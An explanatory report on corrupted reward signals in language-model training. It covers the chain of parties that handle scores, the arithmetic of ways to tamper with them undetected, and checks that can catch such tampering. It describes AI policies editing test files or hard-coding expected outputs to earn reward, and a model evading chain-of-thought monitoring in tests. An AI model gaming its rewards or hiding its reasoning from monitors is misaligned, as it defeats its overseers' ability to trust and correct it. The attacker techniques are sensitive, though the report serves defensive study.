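# Corrupted Reward Signals in AI Training: Reward Models, Scoring APIs and Human Labellers

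## How scores train a model, and who supplies them

Developers train AI language models partly with scores. A score, or reward, is a number that rates one response to one prompt. Training changes the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores often come from outside the developer's own systems. Contract workers compare responses, users click a thumbs-up, other organisations publish scoring models for download, and remote services return a score on request. When error or tampering makes the scores wrong, the reward signal is corrupt, but the model still learns from it.

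A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. That alone does not make it a useful assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They used scores to train a model to follow instructions.

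The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Practitioners call the model being trained the policy. The grader is whatever returns the score, and it can be a few lines of code, another trained model or a web service.

In each round of training, the training code takes a prompt and has the policy write several responses, and the grader gives each response a number. The code then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numerical settings that determine its output, so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. It can do this without any information about why a response got its score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers training OpenAI models on their own tasks, describes this same cycle, which repeats until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

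### Preference pairs and reward models

No program can check whether a letter of complaint or a piece of career advice is good, so developers ask people to judge them. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

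Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a model called InstructGPT this way. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply workers for small online tasks. The contractors wrote example responses and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the contractors would prefer. The reward model then supplied the scores while the policy trained on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

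Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the model reflected the judgement of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

To turn comparisons into numbers, a reward model typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

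P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2 points above B, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.135), so labellers should prefer A about 88% of the time. A gap of 4 points gives 98%.

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. Suppose the model currently scores A 2 points higher than B. If the labeller also chose A, the loss on that pair is 0.13 and the model barely changes. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 2.13. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the most influence on the next adjustment.

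The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If a developer added 10 to the score of every response to a prompt, every predicted preference would stay the same, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. They also state that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

That second result concerns the usual training objective, which contains a brake as well as a reward:

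average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.5. Lowering β therefore gives the scores more influence over the policy, whether or not they are accurate.

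Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any other grader. DPO replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

### Judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge responses instead. The developer writes instructions for a judge model, which reads each response and returns a number. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy, giving a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A simple text match checks the verdict and returns 0 or 1. A judge model compares the explanation with the policy and a reference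 answer, and gives 1.0 if it is fully correct, 0.75 if it has minor omissions, and so on down to 0. The final score is the average of the two, so a correct verdict with a slightly incomplete explanation earns 0.875.

Reward models and LLM judges remain the main source of scores for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Researchers call the training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preferences and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

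Mathematics and programming allow stricter scoring. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a setup that keeps the RLHF objective, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the policy's answer with the known one; for code, it runs a suite of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which the score is either 1 or 0. Developers also combine checks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) mentions separate components for correctness, adequate citation and declining to answer when the model should. By 2026, RLVR had become a standard recipe for training models on reasoning tasks, according to *MURPHY* (Soatto, 2026).

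The term "verifiable" is a slight overstatement. The check is automatic, but someone wrote the tests and the answer key, and the policy learns whatever those reward.

### From four scores to a weight update

Raw scores do not go straight into the update. The training code first has to decide whether a score is good for that particular prompt, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, relies on an extra network that estimates what score to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each response with its siblings:

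training weight = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This training weight is called the advantage. It applies to a single response in a single update and is not one of the weights inside the network.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's training weight is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The right answer gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The four weights sum to zero.

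These figures follow the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of responses. Some software divides by one less than that number, which would change the standard deviation to 0.5 and the weights to +1.5 and −0.5 but leave their signs the same.

Every token in a response receives the response's weight. The update makes each token of the right answer more probable in its context and each token of the wrong answers less probable, within a cap on how far any probability can move at once. If muddled reasoning leads to a correct answer, the update reinforces all of that reasoning too.

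Adding 100 to all four scores raises the mean to 100.25 but leaves the distances from it at 0.75 and −0.25 and the standard deviation at 0.433, so the training weights are again +1.73 and −0.58. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the weights either, because the distances and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. The weights depend on how the responses to one prompt compare with each other, which is one reason a wrong score can be hard to notice. Swapping the scores of two responses, for example, doesn't change the group's average.

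If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the grader on that prompt. Software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version in *OR Else* (2026). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A lone score that differs from the rest of its group therefore gets an unusually large weight. With two right answers out of four, each right answer gets a weight of +1, while a single right answer out of eight gets about +2.65.

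### The path of one score

Suppose a developer wants a better customer-service assistant and rents or downloads most of what the work requires. The process that produces the score used in training begins months earlier, when a labelling vendor recruits, instructs and pays workers. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one of the responses. Ordinary users can also act as labellers when a product collects their ratings. The vendor delivers thousands of its labellers' choices, and a dataset host, typically a public website for sharing machine-learning files, stores them for others to download. A reward-model publisher, perhaps a university group or a rival company, trains a reward model on that dataset and releases it.

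The training run starts after that. The developer uploads prompts to a training platform, which holds the policy and runs the loop. The policy writes four responses, and the platform sends each one to the grader host, the company whose machines run the reward model. The request may travel through a router, a service that forwards every request and reply between a client and several model providers. Companies use routers, such as the Model Router that Microsoft (2025) offers its cloud customers, to reach many models through one connection. The grader host computes a number for each response and sends it back the same way. The platform turns the four numbers into training weights and updates the policy.

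Seven parties have now handled the score or something it depends on: labelling vendor, labeller, dataset host, reward-model publisher, training platform, grader host and router. Some have much more influence over the scores than others. A single labeller judges a few hundred comparisons among many thousands, and those judgements affect the scores only if they change what the reward model learns. The publisher influences every score the reward model gives. The grader host or router could change the finished score before it reaches the training code. Automatic checks involve far fewer parties, because tests that run inside the training platform need neither a labeller nor a reward model, though the developer may still have downloaded the problems and the answer key from a dataset host.

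One company often plays several of these parts, and a large laboratory may play nearly all of them except the labeller.

Scores can still affect what users see after training ends. A developer can have the finished model write several answers to each question and show the user only the highest-scoring one, which engineers call best-of-n sampling. Developers also use scores on a set of validation prompts to help decide when to stop training and which saved version of the model to release.

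### Graders that cloud providers sell

Cloud companies rent out the whole training loop as reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, and the provider runs the rest. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists several kinds of grader that customers can choose from on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers reinforcement fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for AI models. AWS's technical specification, *GraderConfig*, lists only one grader type, a Lambda function, which is a short program that AWS runs on demand. A Bedrock customer training one of Amazon's own Nova models can instead pick a judge model and write instructions for it, but AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* explains that the service converts that choice into a Lambda function too.

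| Grader | What produces the score | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Azure text comparison | A text match (0 or 1) or a measure of similarity to a reference text | Inside Microsoft's service |
| Azure model grader | A language model following the customer's instructions | Inside Microsoft's service |
| Azure Python grader | The customer's code, with no network access and a two-minute limit | Inside Microsoft's service |
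| Azure endpoint grader | A program that Azure calls over the web | On whatever machine answers the call |
| Azure multigrader | An arithmetic formula over the scores of other graders | Inside Microsoft's service |
| Bedrock Lambda function | The customer's code, which may call judge models or outside services | On AWS, and on any outside service the code calls |

The last column matters most for security. An Azure Python grader cannot contact anything outside its sandbox, so nobody on the internet can alter its score in transit. An endpoint grader fetches the score from elsewhere. A Lambda function can compute the score itself or fetch it. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* says that customers' code may integrate external APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another, and may run for up to 15 minutes. The function returns a short record to Bedrock with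 an identifier, a total score such as 0.85, and the component scores.

Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use deterministic graders (text matches, Python code and endpoints) by default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible than judge models. An endpoint may not be deterministic, however, since Microsoft does not control what the remote program does. Microsoft also warns that if someone mistakenly gives the reference answer one field name in the grader and another in the data file, the job may fail silently or score incorrectly.

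Some of these products are no longer open to everyone. Bedrock's service is the most stable. AWS launched it in December 2025 for one model, Nova 2 Lite. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* announced the extension to open-weight models. In August 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Lambda and model-based reward functions.

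In June 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning on Azure for two OpenAI models, o4-mini to any customer and GPT-5 by invitation. Its endpoint grader was in private preview, with no published interface. Microsoft's retirement schedule at the time withdrew the base o4-mini model on 16 October 2026 but let existing customers continue training it until at least 16 April 2027. On that schedule, new customers can no longer train o4-mini, and they need an invitation to train GPT-5. Microsoft's named graders (GPT-4o, o3-mini and the GPT-4.1 family) also had retirement dates between August and October 2026, and it is unclear from the schedule whether they continue to work as graders after that.

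OpenAI always confined graders to its own systems. Greenblatt, in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, found that customers could use neither human graders nor models from other companies. OpenAI is now ending its fine-tuning service, which it closed to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner, because it supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

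## What counts as a corrupted reward

A score can be wrong because something changed it on its way to the training code, or because the developer chose a poor way to measure quality. To tell these problems apart, the developer needs to compare three quantities. True quality is how good a response is by the standard the developer cares about. The agreed score is the score the developer's chosen procedure (a rule, a set of instructions or a particular grader version) gives that response. The delivered score is the number that reaches the training code.

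Integrity means that the delivered score is the agreed score. Validity means that the agreed score measures true quality. Suppose a company wants its customer-service assistant to give accurate answers about refunds, and it uses a judge model that is too easily impressed by a confident tone:

| Reply | True quality | Agreed score | Delivered score | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nothing |
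| Wrong deadline, confident tone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Validity |
| Correct deadline, score altered by a router | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Integrity |
| Wrong deadline, confident tone, score altered by a router | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Both |

In the last row, the two errors cancel and the policy gets a sensible score. Integrity has still failed, because whoever runs the router controls the score and may change the next one for the worse.

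The company can test integrity by running the judge again on the same replies and comparing the scores. That would not reveal the problem in the second row, since the judge would give 0.9 again. To find it, someone has to look up the refund deadline.

Judge models and people don't always give the same reply the same score twice, so the agreed score is often a range of possible scores with a probability for each. The reward then has integrity if the delivered score is drawn according to those probabilities. If a judge gives a reply 0.75 on 70% of runs and 1.0 on the rest, either score is faithful, but twenty scores of 1.0 in a row would be strong evidence of interference.

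The same test applies to the steps before the grader. If someone reverses labels in a preference dataset, a reward model trained on it will still compute its scores correctly from its weights, so a check of the grader alone would find nothing wrong. Integrity failed earlier, when the labels no longer followed the labelling guidelines. A reward is corrupted, in the narrow sense, if integrity fails anywhere between the labeller and the weight update, whether by accident or on purpose.

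*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses "corrupted" more broadly. It distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game scores highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Nothing altered the boat's score, but the game's designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Under the narrow definition, the shower example is a failure of integrity and the boat race is a failure of validity.

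Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot detect corruption from observed rewards alone. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so earning more in one means earning less in the other. Without some assumption about the corruption, every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. All the paper's positive results assume that the designers have protected some situations from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

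### Noise, bias and reward hacking

Labellers misread responses and click the wrong button. Developers expect this, and such errors are part of the range of labels that the agreed procedure produces. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the Bradley–Terry probability P becomes

P′ = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Suppose two responses' scores should differ by 2 points, so that labellers prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, that figure drops to about 80%, and a reward model that fits those labels learns a gap of 1.4 points. It still scores the better response higher. If an attacker instead reverses the same number of labels, all on a topic that makes up 10% of the data, the model learns a gap of −2 on that topic, and the other 90% of the data looks normal.

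Bias also pushes scores in one direction, but it can arise when everyone follows the procedure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how far preference models (reward models and automated judges) rely on superficial features such as wordiness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A policy trained on such scores learns to pad its answers. This is reward hacking, but the integrity of the reward signal is intact because the grader returned the score it was built to return.

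It can be hard to tell whether labellers followed the procedure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The policy copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, which suggests a validity failure. Another explanation in the paper is that labellers could work faster by mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. If they did this instead of applying the instructions, integrity failed as well.

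A policy can also change its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. For example, a policy trained to write programs that pass a set of tests might edit the test file so that every program passes. The agreed tests then never run, so this is a failure of integrity, with the policy as the attacker. If the policy instead writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, the agreed tests still run, and the policy has hacked the reward. A response that persuades a judge model to give it full marks is closer to reward hacking, because the agreed judge still scored it.

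### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker who just wants a worse model could reverse or scramble all the scores, but the developer would probably notice the decline. A bias on one topic, such as a company's products or a political dispute, is less conspicuous because most of the model's behaviour stays the same. With a backdoor, the attacker makes unwanted behaviour score well only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. This is even harder to find because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger.

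An attack aimed at one domain may affect others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. An attacker targeting one subject might therefore cause much wider damage and be easier to catch, although mildly slanted preferences could have different effects from openly harmful ones.

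What an attacker can achieve depends on access. Write access lets someone set or alter a label, a score or a grader. Influence means changing something that a score depends on without being able to set the score, and observation means only reading. Most of the parties that handle a score have a mixture:

| Party | Can write | Can influence | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labeller | Their own labels | The reward model trained on them | The prompts and responses assigned to them |
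| User who rates answers | Their own ratings | Any model trained on those ratings | Their own conversations |
| Reward-model publisher | The grader's weights, before download | Every score the grader gives | Nothing in the training run, unless it also hosts the grader |
| Grader host or router | Finished scores | What the policy learns | The responses sent for scoring |
| Insider with access to the training code | Scores, and the code that uses them | What the policy learns | Most of the run |

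Observing a reward cannot by itself corrupt it, but it helps an attacker with write access choose which scores to change. It can also expose flaws in a grader that a policy or user could exploit.

### Five hard cases

The 2019 paper also describes the best-known case of accidental corruption. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone, a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Presumably the penalty was part of the reward, so its sign was flipped twice and it still kept the policy close to the natural language of its starting model. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because the flipped reward favoured low ratings, the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening was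 innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

This was a corrupted reward, even though nobody intended it, because the labels were sound but the training used their opposite. The sign may have changed inside the training code, after the correct score had arrived, but the reward still counts as corrupted because the policy learns from whatever number the update uses. This is a reason to measure the delivered score just before the update.

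Labels can be corrupt even when the labeller sincerely rejects the guidelines. Suppose the guidelines favour responses that decline to give drug dosages, and a labeller who thinks this endangers patients keeps choosing responses that give them. Those labels are corrupt because the developer asked the labeller to apply the guidelines and the labeller did not. The labeller may be right about the patients, in which case the corrupt labels are more valid than faithful ones would be. If the developer had asked for personal opinions, the same choices would be faithful. In practice it is hard to tell a dissenter from someone struggling with a difficult task. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to label summaries consistently even when they did the work themselves, because competing summaries had different faults.

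A labeller who secretly submits a chatbot's verdicts also breaks integrity if the developer asked for human judgement. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

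Labels that secretly come from a chatbot can mislead a developer even if the chatbot labels better than a tired contractor. Many developers use judge models openly, but they know what they are getting and can plan their checks accordingly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade a model, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. A developer who believes such labels are independent human opinion could badly overestimate a model.

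A vendor might replace its reward model without telling customers. If the customer had agreed to use a specific version, integrity fails, even if the new version is better. If the contract promised only the vendor's latest model, the scores are faithful, but the customer still needs to investigate whether they are valid. The change can do harm even when both versions rank responses identically. For example, a training group might contain four equally good responses, with the vendor switching versions partway through scoring them. The old version gives two of them 1 point each. The new version, which scores everything 2 points higher, gives the other two 3 points each. The training weights are then −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the policy learns to prefer whichever responses the new version happened to score.

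The last case is a developer that orders labellers to favour a political line. The reward is not corrupted, because the delivered scores are exactly what the agreed procedure gives, and they measure what the developer cares about. Many people will find this verdict too lenient, since a model trained on uncorrupted rewards could give users propaganda. One could instead define true quality by the interests of users or the public, which would make the scores invalid. They would still have integrity, so more security between the labeller and the training code would not help. If one manager gave the order secretly, against company policy, the labels would be corrupt, because that manager would have no authority to change the procedure.

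### The public record

As of December 2026, there is no clear public case of someone deliberately corrupting a production model's reward and changing how the model behaves. The 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic was a failure in a deployed model, but it had no known attacker.

The most direct admission comes from an anonymous contractor for various AI companies, who told Cox that they paid no attention and chose at random, or purposely picked the worst output, sometimes to sabotage training. Purposely picking the worst output is deliberate reward corruption. But this is one person's account, it names no company, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. That doubt is reasonable if the sabotage is spread evenly over the data. If one of 300 equally busy labellers reversed every label, a score gap of 2 points would shrink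 to about 1.98.

A better-documented act of sabotage took place at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024). It called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern according to Insurance Journal (2024). The company alleged that the intern had tampered with a research team's code in June and July 2024 because the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The intern repeatedly denied involvement.

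The most detailed allegations are unconfirmed and come from anonymous people who say they worked with the intern. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* reports their claims that the intern altered random seeds and optimisation code, killed experiments partway through, and changed the weights of colleagues' models. ByteDance said the interference did not affect its large models or commercial projects. None of the alleged acts involves a reward or a label, so the case does not qualify as reward corruption. Tampering with optimisation code changes what a model learns, just as tampering with its scores does, and an insider with such access could probably have altered rewards as well, but nobody has alleged that this happened.

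Poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, can target the text from which models first learn language rather than their rewards. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a campaign of this kind that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' web crawlers will collect it.

The broadest search for hidden tampering was TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote that tests on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They knew of no backdoors with hidden triggers in real use, but cited attempts to manipulate Gmail's spam filter by gradually shifting what it treats as unwanted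 mail. These attempts may be the nearest precedent in a production system, although a spam filter is a classifier, not a policy trained on rewards.

These negative findings are weak evidence that large language models are clean. Reese and colleagues concluded that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for models of that size. Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the sabotage only in October, after accounts of it had spread on Chinese social media.

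## Why a wrong score is hard to notice

A developer who looks for a corrupted reward may still not find it. Each score is just a number, and most tasks have no independent correct value to compare it with. A training run also produces more scores than anyone can read. The training code uses only the differences between scores, and a batch of wrong scores can have the same average and spread as a batch of correct ones. Each of these points is open to objection, and some of the objections suggest checks that work.

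### Numbers without reasons

The training code makes the same weight update for a score of 0.3 whether the reply was rude, the reply gave the wrong date, or someone changed the score before it reached the code.

Developers can ask some graders, such as Microsoft's model graders, to give a reason for each score. The explanation helps reveal mistakes, such as a judge model marking down a reply for omitting a deadline that the reply states. It also helps reveal crude tampering, because if a router lowers a score without changing the explanation, the explanation will still praise the reply. But the training update uses only the score, so explanations help only if a person or another model reads them. Whoever controls the grader can also make the explanation match a false score.

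Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can also search it for signs that the policy is exploiting the grader. This search is more useful against reward hacking than against outside tampering, since the policy usually has no information about who altered its scores. It may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed.

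### No answer key

To show that a score is wrong, the developer needs a more accurate score to compare it with. For career advice or a research plan, the only comparison is usually someone else's opinion, and competent people disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree when scoring proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals in response to prompts. For each prompt, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

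The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. On these relatively clear cases, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

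The 77% and the 60% are both imprecise. The models' confidence intervals extend about 10 percentage points either way. The human estimate sometimes combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different prompts. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

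This much honest disagreement makes a dishonest labeller hard to detect. If an honest expert agrees with the reference labels 77% of the time, a saboteur of equal skill who reverses one label in ten would still agree about 72% of the time. That gap would take about 240 comparisons to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

Wrong scores are easier to notice in mathematics and programming. If the developer has the answer key, a short program can find every right answer that was given a score of 0. This is a strong check, but it covers only the tasks that have a key, and an attacker who wants to slant a model's product recommendations has no reason to change its algebra scores. Good results on checkable tasks also don't guarantee good work elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks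 from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that top its index of benchmark results. Even in mathematics and programming, the automatic check may be too weak.

### Too many scores to read

Suppose a modest training run has 10,000 prompts and the policy writes eight responses to each. One pass through the prompts produces 80,000 scores. At 30 seconds per score, one person would need about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work, to check them all. Checking would take far longer if the responses were long reports or programs.

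Nobody needs to read them all, however, because a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one score from any topic that makes up 1% of the data. If an attacker has reversed the scores on that topic, a careful reader with the right expertise may well notice. A smaller bias is harder to spot. If honest scores on similar responses typically differ by a whole point, a score that seems half a point too high is almost no evidence of bias.

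### Swapping two scores

Training uses only the differences between scores, so a grader that is uniformly too generous does no harm. But the developer also has no fixed scale for spotting a wrong score from a reward model. Pass–fail tests do have a fixed scale, so a score of 5 would be an obvious fault, but a 1 that should have been a 0 would still look normal.

Take the earlier group of four answers to a mathematics problem, of which only A is right, and swap the scores of A and B:

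| Answer | Correct score | Training weight | Score after swap | Training weight after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433 both before and after. Every other statistic that ignores which answer got which score is also unchanged, including the maximum, the median and the full list of values. But the update now makes the wrong answer B more probable and the right answer A less probable.

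An attacker would not have to do this in every group. Suppose many groups look like this one, and in half of them the attacker moves the 1 to the same kind of wrong answer. Right answers and that kind of wrong answer then both get an average weight of +0.58. If the attacker does this in more than half the groups, training favours that kind of wrong answer.

The swap doesn't change the statistics of the current batch, but it can lower the average score in later ones. As right answers become rarer, more groups contain four wrong answers and have no score of 1 to move. A developer would probably notice the drop if it happened across the whole run. But if the attacker limits the swaps to 1% of prompts, and the share of right answers on those prompts falls from 25% to zero, the overall average drops by only 0.0025.

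### The arithmetic of a small bias

A small bias can be hard to notice in an average. Suppose uncorrupted scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer knows what their mean should be. If someone adds 0.5 to the scores on 1% of prompts, the overall mean shifts by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The average of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, which is the typical distance between that average and the true mean. A shift of 0.005 equals two standard errors when 2/√n = 0.005, which gives n = 160,000. On the affected topic alone the shift is 0.5, and 2/√n = 0.5 gives n = 16. The 160,000 scores would include about 1,600 from the affected topic, a hundred times as many as the developer needs, but averaging them with the other 158,400 reduces the shift from 0.5 to 0.005.

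The developer usually doesn't know which topic to examine. Testing 100 topics at the two-standard-error threshold would produce several false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.5 standard errors. That takes 49 scores per topic. Even so, the total is far below 160,000:

| Check | What it looks for | Scores needed for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | A shift of 0.005 | 160,000 |
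| Average on the affected topic | A shift of 0.5 | 16 |
| Averages on each of 100 topics | A shift of 0.5 on any of them | 4,900 |
| Rescoring random responses with a trusted copy of the grader | Any difference | About 70 |

The last row assumes that the grader always gives the same response the same score, so a sample reveals the fault if it includes even one altered score. Rescoring about 300 responses raises the chance of this from 50% to 95%. However, rescoring only shows whether scores were altered, not whether the original scores were right.

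The other rows make the developer's task look easier than it is. The mean of honest scores is hard to know during training, because the policy keeps changing and its scores are supposed to rise. The attacker's topic may not match any of the developer's 100 categories. The calculation also treats the bias as a shift in the average, but an attacker can bias the scores without shifting it. Adding 0.5 to the score of every response to a prompt wouldn't change what the policy learns, so to promote a product, the attacker has to score responses that recommend it above those that don't. If half the responses recommend it, adding 0.5 to those and subtracting 0.5 from the rest creates a gap of one point and leaves the average where it was. The standard deviation on that topic would rise from 1 to about 1.12 if the recommendations were unrelated to the honest scores, and an attacker could avoid even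 that increase by swapping scores between responses instead.

### What extra information solves the problem

Better statistics cannot fully remove this difficulty, as the mirror-world proof by Everitt and colleagues implies. Their formal model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function C, which may behave differently in every state:

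observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

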